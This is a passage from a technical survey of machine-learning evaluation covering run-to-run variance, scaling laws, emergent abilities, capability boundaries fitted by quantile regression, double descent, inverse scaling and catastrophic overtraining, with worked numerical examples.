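|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes through the data | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuning BERT-Base | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Fine-tuning BERT-Large | 2.24 | 2.08 |

*Standard deviations across runs in percentage points, from Jordan.*

Most of the variation reflects real differences in quality when training lasts only four passes, or when the model is BERT-Large. Jordan also found larger differences on shifted data. The estimated true accuracy of 1,000 ImageNet classifiers had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches. D'Amour and colleagues likewise found that the scores of their 50 copies of ResNet-50 varied most on altered images.

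How much language models vary between seeds also depends on the kind of training. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of a model with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation of only 0.008 across seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning on programming problems with three seeds, and the average score of a 32-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points. But in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the scores of a fine-tuned 35-billion-parameter model varied between seeds by about twice the benchmark's sampling error of 3.4 points. That was more than the effect of any training change the researchers had tested.

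### When the average splits too

An average can mislead when runs form two groups instead of clustering around it. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random weights and retrained the model with 80 seeds. When 10% of the training data came from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, some models scored near 0% on MMLU and the others scored 25% or more. Guessing gives 25%, so the main difference was whether a model had learned to answer in the required format. With more than 20% MMLU data, all 80 models reached about 25% or better, and the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B did so with 10%.

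The split was sharper in a grammar task, where small models learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler rule based on word order, but the two rules gave different answers on the test sentences. With one mix of training data, most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. The split in these experiments also appeared in the probabilities the models gave to the correct answers, so it wasn't an artefact of marking answers right or wrong. The distribution of overall training loss in the MMLU experiment had only one peak, so a developer could not have detected the split from it.

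Larger models may only move the split to an earlier stage of training. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports that language-model training was largely stable across ten seeds at each of five sizes. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines single abilities in models of the same family. In one test, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Only some of the smallest models learned to do this. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs at each size learned it, but at different points in training.

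The ability appeared suddenly, when parts of the attention mechanism learned to find and copy the earlier numbers. Copying the attention patterns of up to 16 of these parts into the previous saved version of a model gave that version most of the ability. Two runs that end with the same ability can therefore differ completely halfway through training.

Training can also fail under some seeds. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026), eight runs with identical code trained world models, which predict the results of an agent's actions. Five of the runs collapsed while their loss on held-out data kept improving. Collapse doesn't always depend on the seed, though. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter language model learned from answers written by older versions of itself. At each of the higher learning rates tested,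 all three seeds collapsed in the same batch, and at each of the lower ones all three stayed stable.

If runs of the same system can end in very different outcomes, a developer needs to know how often each one occurs. Suppose 80% of runs score 100% and the rest score 0%. The average score is 80%, but no run scores close to that. Three runs would all succeed 51% of the time, and the developer would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

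## Estimating the best performance a training budget can buy

The largest training runs cost too much to repeat, so developers want to estimate the result before they pay for one. They usually train a series of much smaller models and extend the trend to the larger budget. Researchers can also use the scores of thousands of finished models to estimate how high scores reach at each level of training compute.

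### How loss falls as compute grows

A language model trains by predicting each next token of existing text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. A scaling law is a formula for how the loss changes with model size, data or training compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic version:

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α).

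C is the training compute, L∞ is the lower limit on the loss at any budget, and A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to measured losses. The formula is an empirical pattern, not a theorem, and its constants can change with the training method.

Suppose models trained with 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations have losses of 3.00, 2.70 and 2.46. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.30 and the second by 0.24, which is 80% as much. Under the formula, each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by 80% as much as the one before. The next two should lower it by 0.192 and 0.154, so a model trained with 10²³ operations should reach a loss of about 2.11. Small errors in the measured losses grow in the forecast. If the third loss were 2.47 instead of 2.46, the forecast would be 2.16 instead of 2.11.

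Loss falls slowly as training compute grows. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reports that in the best-known early study, the loss fell as C^(−0.050), where C is the compute. At that rate, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

Forecasts of loss can still be very accurate. Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* describes one model from Delphi, an open series of models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. The developers published a forecast of the largest model's final loss in advance, using 1/300 of the compute of its training run. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

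A budget buys the lowest loss only if the developer spends it well. Training takes about 6ND operations for a model with N parameters and D tokens of data, so a larger model leaves less compute for data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use a standard formula that includes both:

L(N, D) = L∞ + a/N^μ + b/D^ν.

With the best split, the excess loss (the part above the floor) falls as C^(−μν/(μ + ν)). For example, if μ and ν are both 0.3, N and D should each grow as the square root of C, and the excess loss falls as C^(−0.15). The early study concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data. Later work found that they should grow at the same rate, which means that GPT-3 and other large models of the time were trained on too little data for their size.

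Developers also have to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. When Lourie and colleagues tried only four combinations of settings for each model size, they could see no scaling law. With 64, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Small models were the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. By the earlier sampling formula, a 95% chance of finding one such combination takes 37 tries for the smaller model and 10 for the larger one. Poor tuning therefore most distorts the results for small models, which the forecast depends on.

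### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

Users care less about loss than about whether the model can do a task. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted such an ability.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has k tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. If token errors are independent, the accuracy is pᵏ. With ten tokens, a steady increase in p looks like a sudden jump in accuracy.

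| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Accuracy on whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

*Answers of ten tokens.*

A short test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will score exactly zero on 100 questions about 90% of the time.

They checked this on arithmetic problems with models from the GPT-3 family. The jumps disappeared when they counted how many tokens were wrong, and on larger tests even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two metrics, one that requires an exact match with the correct answer and one that checks whether the model gave the correct multiple-choice option the highest probability.

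The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes the conclusion that emergent abilities "evaporate", and notes that part of the analysis used a strict threshold for what counts as emergent. Some jumps have causes other than the metric. The split between training runs described in the last section, for example, also appeared in the probabilities. A smoother metric also doesn't help a user who needs the whole answer to be correct, unless it can be converted back into accuracy.

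That conversion is difficult for multiple-choice tests because the score also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. Suppose more training raises the probability of the correct option from 10% to 20%, but raises that of a wrong option from 5% to 25%. The model's choice changes from right to wrong, even though it now gives the correct option a higher probability than before.

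*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in five model families. On ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when the correct answer's probability was compared only with those of the other options, and it was lower still for accuracy.

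### How regular is the scaling of accuracy?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), only 18 of 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse (the next section covers such reversals).

The 39% applies to one collection of models and tasks, and the same task can behave differently in another. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, showed an irregular pattern in one study and a clean trend in another that used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to show no trend in one study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

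Accuracy is more predictable when developers keep the training recipe fixed. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted accuracy Q directly to compute:

−ln Q = A/C^α.

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled Q so that guessing scores zero. If ten times the compute halves −ln Q, an accuracy of 30% rises to 55%, and another tenfold increase raises it to 74%. They fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as many. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points over twelve benchmarks, from 0.5 on the science test SciQ to 5.6 on GSM8K. But they left out results less than five points above chance, so the method can't predict accuracy on a task that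 all the small models fail.

Other forecasts first use compute to predict the loss on correct answers, then use that loss to predict accuracy. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) used this approach to predict a score of 0.384 on a combined benchmark for a model left out of the fit, and the model scored 0.387. Averaging over many tasks probably helped. Krajewski and colleagues argue that errors compound across the two steps, and found that their formula for predicting accuracy directly from compute extrapolated better.

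When small models score near zero, their scores show no trend that can be extended to larger models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) solves this by giving the models hints, such as part of a worked solution. More help raises accuracy in much the same way as more compute does, so the paper fits one curve to both and uses it to predict the accuracy of a larger model without hints.

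One test of the method used Delphi, the model family whose loss was very predictable. Its largest model scored 25.9% on GSM8K. A standard scaling law for accuracy, fitted to models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, predicted a score 13 percentage points too low. Including models trained with up to 10²² operations reduced the error only to 12 points. With hints, the forecast from the smaller set of models was within 3 points of the actual score. Across all the model families and benchmarks in the study, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. All the hints drew on correct solutions, so they would be hard to produce for questions that nobody can solve yet.

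### The capability boundary

All these forecasts concern models trained with the same recipe. Across the field, models with the same training compute can score very differently, mainly because developers use different data and post-training. Post-training is the further training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions or solves problems.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate how high these scores reach for a given amount of compute. Their capability boundary is the score that 98% of post-trained models with that compute do not exceed (the 0.98 quantile). They count only the compute used to train the base model, so dozens of post-trained versions of one base model all count as having the same compute.

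The highest score at each level of compute would be a poor boundary because it depends on how many models people have tried. The best of 10 random models beats about 91% of the population on average, and the best of 1,000 beats about 99.9%. A single unusual model can also set the maximum. A version of Llama-3.2-1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 48% on hard mathematics problems, while the next-best version of the same base model scored 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate why, but overfitting to the benchmark or leaked test questions could produce such a gap.

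### Fitting a curve near the top

Ordinary curve fitting minimises squared errors, which produces a curve through the middle of the data. Quantile regression minimises the pinball loss instead. Let r be a model's score minus the height of the curve. For the 0.98 quantile, the pinball loss is

0.98 · r if r is positive, and 0.02 · |r| if r is negative.

A model above the curve therefore adds 49 times as much loss per point of distance as a model below it. Suppose 100 models have the same compute and three of them score above the curve. Raising the curve slightly reduces the loss from those three by 3 × 0.98 = 2.94 per point and increases the loss from the other 97 by 97 × 0.02 = 1.94, so the total loss falls. If only one model is above the curve, raising the curve removes 0.98 and adds 1.98, so lowering it reduces the total loss. With two models above, both amounts are 1.96 and the curve is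 balanced. The balance is the same whether the top model is one point above the curve or forty, so a single extraordinary score hardly affects the result.

Zhang and colleagues slightly smooth the corner at r = 0 to make the calculation easier. They fit the boundary with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

q(z) = y₀ + h/(1 + e^(−(a + bz))), where z = log₁₀ C.

The curve starts near y₀, rises fastest in the middle and levels off at y₀ + h, which cannot exceed 100%. The parameter b must also be zero or positive, so the curve can never fall as compute grows.

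The data cover about 7,000 checkpoints (saved versions of models) from 2022 to March 2026. About 5,000 of the results already existed, mostly on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that tested open models uniformly until March 2025. Zhang and colleagues ran the remaining tests themselves.

| Benchmark | Task | Boundary at 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% |
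| BBH | Varied hard reasoning tasks | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard mathematics problems | 53.9% |
| MUSR | Multi-step reasoning | 53.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% |

*Estimates by Zhang and colleagues.*

A budget of 10²⁴ operations could, for example, train a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens. Zhang and colleagues describe the boundary as a level that a developer can expect to reach with high probability, but by definition only about 2% of the models exceed it. If each attempt were a random draw from the same population, a developer would need 149 attempts for a 95% chance of exceeding the boundary at least once. A skilled team will do better than a random draw, but the boundary is an upper limit on typical results and doesn't predict how well one planned model will perform.

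Testing thousands of models is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues also looked for a cheaper way to estimate the curve. They used a program to select models that covered all levels of compute and whose scores would most reduce uncertainty about the curve relative to their size. Testing models that made up about 20% of the total parameter count gave almost the same curve as testing all of them. For GPQA and MUSR, 5% was enough.

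### Does the boundary hold for later models?

Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four periods, fitted the boundary to each of the first three and tested it on the period that followed. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, the share of later models at or below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

This result is weaker than it sounds. An error of minus two points means that 4% of the later models exceeded the boundary, twice as many as intended. A boundary that is too high always passes the test, because even one set at 100% for every model would have an error of exactly plus two points. The pinball loss is more informative because it also penalises a boundary that is too high. For later models, averaged over all six tasks, this loss was 21% lower for the sigmoid than for a flat line that ignored compute. Knowing the compute therefore helped, though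 much of the boundary's accuracy came from knowing how high scores on each test usually reach.

On MATH Level 5, a larger share of later models exceeded the boundary than it was designed to allow, especially in the earliest comparison, and the boundary kept rising. IFEval showed a similar but smaller shift. In a separate curve based on parameter count and release date, the estimated MATH Level 5 boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, compared with a rise from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The 54% estimate for 10²⁴ operations pools models from different periods, so it is probably well below the score that the same amount of training compute could achieve by March 2026.

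Scores could also improve because test questions leaked into the training data. Zhang and colleagues looked for this in 90 frontier models by comparing their scores on the AIME 2025 competition with those on an older mathematics test. Models released after the competition did slightly better than expected, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15).

A further check used about 2,400 models that were not on the leaderboard, released between April 2024 and March 2026, including new families such as Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS. The old boundaries still lay above the best scores on most tasks, with the main exceptions again on MATH Level 5. It is not yet known how models released since March 2026 compare. Finding out would require each base model's training compute and its scores on the same six benchmarks under the same test settings.

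### Is the best score monotone in compute?

The formula does not allow the curve to fall, so its upward slope is not evidence that more compute always helps. Zhang and colleagues measured how often scores in the data fell as compute rose. Base models with more compute often scored lower than those with less, but the upper end of the post-trained models' scores rose with compute much more consistently. The researchers also tried predicting performance with a separate constant for each range of compute, which allowed the prediction to fall from one range to the next. This method predicted the performance of later models slightly less well than the sigmoid, so preventing the curve from falling did no visible harm.

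Selection is one likely reason for the difference. Developers had posted more than 600 versions of Llama-3-8B alone, and a high quantile leaves out the versions that turned out badly, whereas a base model's score is not selected in this way. The gap between base models and the boundary also depends on the task. Base models already scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, but on MATH Level 5 and IFEval they scored far below it and gained a lot from post-training.

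If the boundary never falls as compute increases, the corner rule from the first section applies, and the boundary's value at the largest budget a developer is considering is also an upper bound for every smaller budget. But extra compute doesn't always raise the boundary. On an older version of the leaderboard, extra compute eventually brought little or no gain on every benchmark except MMLU, perhaps because the tests were too old or their questions had leaked. Among frontier models, scores clearly rose with compute on GPQA Diamond but not on MATH Level 5.

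### A boundary around existing models

The estimated boundary describes models that people have already built, so a new training method can exceed it at any budget. Zhang and colleagues note that too many new models would then fall above the curve, and that testers should fit it again. Testers can detect the problem only after those models exist. The estimate could also be too low from the start if a family of models is unusually good for its compute but rare in the data.

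The boundary also gives little information about the worst result a training budget can produce. Quantile regression could estimate a lower curve in the same way, for example by fitting the 0.02 quantile instead of the 0.98 quantile. But developers rarely publish models from failed training runs, so a lower curve fitted to public models would probably be too high.

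## When larger models or more data give worse results

The scaling laws and the capability boundary in the last section use curves in which performance can only improve as training compute grows, but measured performance sometimes gets worse. More data can raise a model's error, a larger model can follow an instruction less often, and a model trained on more text can score lower after fine-tuning. The corner rule, which measures only the two ends of a range, fails in such cases.

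### Double descent in linear regression

A linear model predicts a number by multiplying each of p features by a parameter and adding up the results. Suppose the true relation has this form, plus random noise with variance σ². The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the signal strength r² is the sum of the squared true parameters. Least squares fitting sets the parameters to minimise the sum of squared errors on n training samples. If p is larger than n, many sets of parameters fit the samples perfectly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared parameters.

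The excess error is the average squared error on new data beyond the unavoidable σ². With g = p/n, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give its value when n and p are large:

σ² g/(1 − g) if g < 1,

r² (1 − 1/g) + σ²/(g − 1) if g > 1.

Below g = 1, all excess error comes from fitting noise. Above g = 1, the samples cover only n of the p possible directions, so the fit misses a share 1 − n/p of the signal. The first term is the error from this missed signal, and the second is the error from fitting noise.

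| Samples (n) | g | Excess error, plain least squares | Excess error, best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 90 | 1.11 | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1 | no finite limit | 1.8 |
| 110 | 0.91 | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

*Values for p = 100, σ² = 1 and r² = 5, from the formulas for large problems. The ridge penalty is explained below.*

Raising the number of samples, n, from 50 to 90 cuts the missed signal from 2.5 to 0.5 but raises the noise term from 1 to 9, so the total error rises from 3.5 to 9.5. The error falls until n is about 55, climbs to a peak at n = 100 and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. It doesn't drop back below 3.5 until n reaches 129. A tester who measured only at 50 and 200 samples would get errors of 3.5 and 1.0 and miss the peak.

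### Why the error peaks at g = 1

When the number of samples n equals the number of parameters p, only one choice of parameters fits all the samples, and it also fits their noise. For example, a model might have two parameters whose true values are both 1. The first sample has features (1, 0), so its true answer is 1, but noise makes it 1.1. With only this sample, the smallest parameters that fit are 1.1 and 0, and their squared errors add up to 0.01 + 1 = 1.01.

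The second sample has features (1, 0.1). Its true answer is 1.1, but noise makes the recorded value 1.0. To fit both samples, the first parameter must stay at 1.1 and the second must be (1.0 − 1.1)/0.1 = −1. The squared errors in the parameters now add up to 0.01 + 4 = 4.01, so the extra sample has made the model about four times worse.

The second sample was harmful because it pointed in almost the same direction as the first. Nakkiran (2019) explains in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* that this is typical when the number of samples n is close to the number of parameters p. Most of a new sample then lies in directions that earlier samples already cover, and fitting it involves dividing by the small part that is new, which magnifies the noise. With far fewer samples than parameters, each sample still adds a large new component.

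### How regularisation removes the peak

Regularisation discourages extreme parameters. Ridge regression, a common form, adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the training error. For the linear model above with normally distributed features, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, prove that the best penalty is λ = pσ²/r², whatever the number of samples. The excess error is then the average over possible training sets of

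Σᵢ σ²/(sᵢ² + λ),

where sᵢ measures how strongly the samples cover direction i. Adding a sample can never lower any of the p values of sᵢ, when they are ranked by size, so no term can rise. More data therefore never hurts on average. In the example λ is 20, so each of the 100 terms is at most 1/20 and the total cannot exceed 5. Without the penalty, a single sᵢ close to zero can make the error enormous.

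A developer does not know σ² or r², but can test several penalties on held-out samples. Hastie and colleagues prove that, for large problems, a penalty chosen by cross-validation, which holds out each sample in turn, works as well as the best penalty.

The guarantee that well-tuned ridge regression benefits from more data does not hold for every data distribution. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues constructed a distribution with one reliable feature and one rare, very noisy feature. Even with the best penalty, the expected error rose slightly, from below 8.157 with one sample to above 8.179 with two.

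### Double descent in deep networks

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the same peak in image classifiers and translation models. The number of samples a network can fit depends on its training as well as its parameter count, so they defined effective model complexity as the largest number of samples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. They predicted that the peak would appear where this number is close to the number of training samples.

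In "Deep Double Descent", Nakkiran et al. trained ResNet18 image classifiers of different widths on CIFAR-10, with wrong labels on some of the images. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak near the size that could just fit the training data, and fell again. The test error of a large network also fell, rose and fell again during training, while a medium-sized network did best if training stopped early.

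More data moved the peak in test loss towards larger models, because fitting more samples takes a larger model. Some transformers trained to translate German to English had a higher test loss with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000.

Wrong labels made the peak higher, but a peak sometimes appeared without them. With correct labels, ResNet18 showed only a plateau on CIFAR-10 but a clear peak on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes.

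As in linear regression, the effect depends mostly on how the networks are trained. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-100 with weight decay, the equivalent of a ridge penalty for networks. When they used the best weight decay for each network size, test error fell almost steadily as size increased. No single value was best for every size, so a developer who enlarges a model without retuning weight decay may still see the peak. In *Deep Double Descent*, stopping training when test error was lowest also removed most of the peaks, though one remained for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100.

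Developers can often predict this kind of reversal, because training error approaches zero near the peak in test error. The pattern can also appear in small training runs, although Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues had no formula for the width of the range where the reversal occurs.

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how large language models scale, perhaps because of how developers train them. Double descent is therefore a poor explanation for a large language model that does worse than a small one. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) notes that researchers had described the effect about three decades before it became a puzzle of deep learning.

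### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Language models can get worse at a task while their loss keeps improving, because predicting text is a different goal from answering correctly. This is called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find examples, with prizes of up to $100,000. The organizers received 99 entries and tested them on models trained with about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. Some of these models were private, so contestants could not tailor their questions to them.

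Eleven tasks won third prizes of $5,000. No entry won a higher prize, partly because many did not show that the failure would matter in practice. The tasks were easy for people, who agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time. McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes of the failures.

| Proposed cause | Example | Correct answer | Tempting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the instruction | End the saying "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" | heavy | fonder |
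| Imitation of human mistakes | If John has a pet, it is a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | yes | no |
| An easier task is a distraction | Which is a beagle not a type of, a dog or a pigeon? | pigeon | dog |
| Correct but misleading examples | Was it right to take a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, if it happened to win? | no | yes |

The bet in the last row loses $46.70 on average. In every worked example before it, good bets won and bad bets lost, so a model could get all of those examples right from the result alone. McKenzie and colleagues call this task Hindsight Neglect.

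These causes are plausible but unproven, because the researchers sorted the tasks after seeing them and did not test each cause separately. Training models to follow instructions did not always help. When asked to repeat a sentence while keeping its spelling mistakes, models with this training showed a stronger decline than others.

### Curves that turn upwards

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the eleven tasks in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. The largest PaLM model used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, scores fell and then rose as the models grew, a pattern called U-shaped scaling, and on one they rose with every increase in model size.

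| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect (judging bets) | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
| Modus Tollens (the pet question) | 100% | 0% | 57.7% | 76.0% |
| Sig Figs (rounding numbers) | 40.8% | 37.8% | 26.8% | 59.9% |
| Memo Trap (changing a saying) | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| Redefine (using a new meaning of a symbol) | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| Repetitive Algebra (solving simple equations) | 22.0% | 39.9% | 44.6% | 90.6% |

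*Accuracy of PaLM models with 1 to 540 billion parameters on six of the tasks.*

Wei and colleagues suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor the distracting one, medium models can do only the distracting one, and large models can do the real one. A simple model of a two-choice test shows how this would produce a U. Suppose a model solves a share t of the questions properly, falls for the distraction on a share d, and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then

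t + (1 − t − d)/2 = 1/2 + (t − d)/2.

Accuracy falls below 50% when d exceeds t. The 20.0% accuracy on Hindsight Neglect would mean that d was 60 percentage points larger than t, and the 88.3% accuracy would mean that t was about 77 points larger than d. Wei and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

The corner rule fails badly on these tasks. On Hindsight Neglect, measuring only the smallest and largest PaLM models would suggest a range of 46.7% to 88.3% and miss the 20.0% scored by a model between them. On Modus Tollens, the smallest and largest models give a range of 76% to 100%, but a model between them got every question wrong.

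The largest PaLM model beat the smallest on only two of the six U-shaped tasks, Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs, so a U-shaped trend does not mean that a task is solved.

### The model, the prompt or the test?

The design of the test accounts for part of the effect. The correct answer to every Modus Tollens question is "yes", so a small model that always answers "yes" scores 100% without any reasoning. A slight shift towards "no" can take the score from 100% to zero. The change in behaviour is real, but it is weak evidence that the larger model is worse at logic.

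Inverse scaling also depends on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues put one solved example before each question, none of the eleven tasks still showed inverse scaling, but this result depended on which example they used. On a task that asks for an unexpected end to a pattern, the largest PaLM scored 24.4% with a random example for each question and 0.2% with the same example every time.

Letting the models reason step by step helped much more. All four sizes scored above 99% on Modus Tollens, and the largest PaLM's score on the negated questions, such as the one about beagles, rose from 40.0% to 89.0%. Many of the failures therefore came from larger models answering immediately under a particular prompt, rather than from a lack of ability.

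The results of smaller models could not reliably predict any of these reversals. On Hindsight Neglect, accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again for GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% for GPT-4. The opposite happened on a task where models had to copy or capitalise a sentence without obeying a command hidden in it. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ training operations and then declined, probably because the larger models had become better at following commands, including the hidden one. The task was scored by loss, so growing confidence in wrong answers could also account for some of the decline.

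Performance after less training was also a poor guide to performance after more. McKenzie and colleagues tested saved versions of Anthropic's models from different points in training. On the task of copying mistakes, the largest model's accuracy switched between rising and falling several times within one training run.

### From GPT-4 to newer models

GPT-4 did well on several of the tasks, including the pet question and the equations, but on Memo Trap it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the contest's results to explain inverse scaling. But the models tested are now several generations old, so we can't tell from these results how the models of 2026 would score. Wei and colleagues' experiments suggest that models that reason before answering should do much better on most of these tasks.

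More recently, *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) tested open models with up to 405 billion parameters on ordinary benchmarks and found 115 problems on which larger models did worse. The share of these problems ranged from 3.9% of a science and mathematics benchmark to 11.3% of BoolQ. On such problems, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48% to 68%, and those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41% to 54%.

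The paper describes the effect as very large, but selection can explain some of its size. If problems are chosen because small models beat large ones on them, the gap on those problems will be big even if part of it is luck. A fairer estimate would use one group of models to choose the problems and another to measure the gap. The paper's title indicates that limiting answer length reversed the ranking, so the prompt seems to matter here too.

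An average over a whole benchmark would hide these problems, since large models can do worse than smaller ones on 4% to 11% of the questions and still score higher overall. Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy on some tasks, as *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes and the next section explains.

### Catastrophic overtraining

Developers often train small models on far more text than scaling laws recommend for a given budget, because small models are cheaper to run. The usual recommendation is about 20 tokens per parameter, but Llama-3-8B was trained on nearly 1,900. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that this extra pretraining can make the finished model worse, an effect they call catastrophic overtraining.

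Their main evidence comes from OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters and public checkpoints from throughout its training. They fine-tuned several of these checkpoints to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each. Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always gave better scores. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on standard benchmarks such as ARC. Its results roughly matched those of a checkpoint trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

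A tester who compared only 1.5 and 3 trillion tokens would conclude that the extra data had made no difference, and would miss the best model, which lies between them. On Hindsight Neglect, testing only the two ends of the range would have missed the worst result instead.

The proposed mechanism is that longer pretraining makes a model's parameters more sensitive to change. Fine-tuning has to change them, and in doing so it damages some of what the model has already learned. Near a low point of the loss, moving the parameters a distance z raises the loss by roughly

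h z²/2,

where h is the sharpness, or how steeply the loss curves upwards in that direction. If h doubles, the same change does twice the damage. Suppose extra pretraining lowers the loss from 2.50 to 2.45 but raises the damage from fine-tuning from 0.04 to 0.10. The final loss then goes up, from 2.54 to 2.55.

Springer and colleagues tested this on models with 15 to 90 million parameters, trained on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They added random noise of a fixed size to the finished parameters. The noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer, and beyond a certain point the damage outweighed the gains from the extra pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. Larger changes to the parameters made the turning point come earlier, while smaller changes delayed it but limited what the model could learn from fine-tuning.

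In the main comparison, the OLMo-1B checkpoints all came from a single run in which the learning rate fell over time, so later checkpoints differed in learning rate as well as in data. The small controlled runs also removed this flaw, because the learning rate fell to zero for every model.

### Is the extra data to blame?

Later work attributes much of the problem to the learning rate. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) find that lowering the learning rate during pretraining makes the model sharper, which increases forgetting during fine-tuning. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests remedies on models with 60 million parameters. A training method that avoids sharp solutions delayed overtraining. Starting from a higher learning rate, or lowering it over a shorter period, also improved the tradeoff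 between learning the new task and forgetting old ones.

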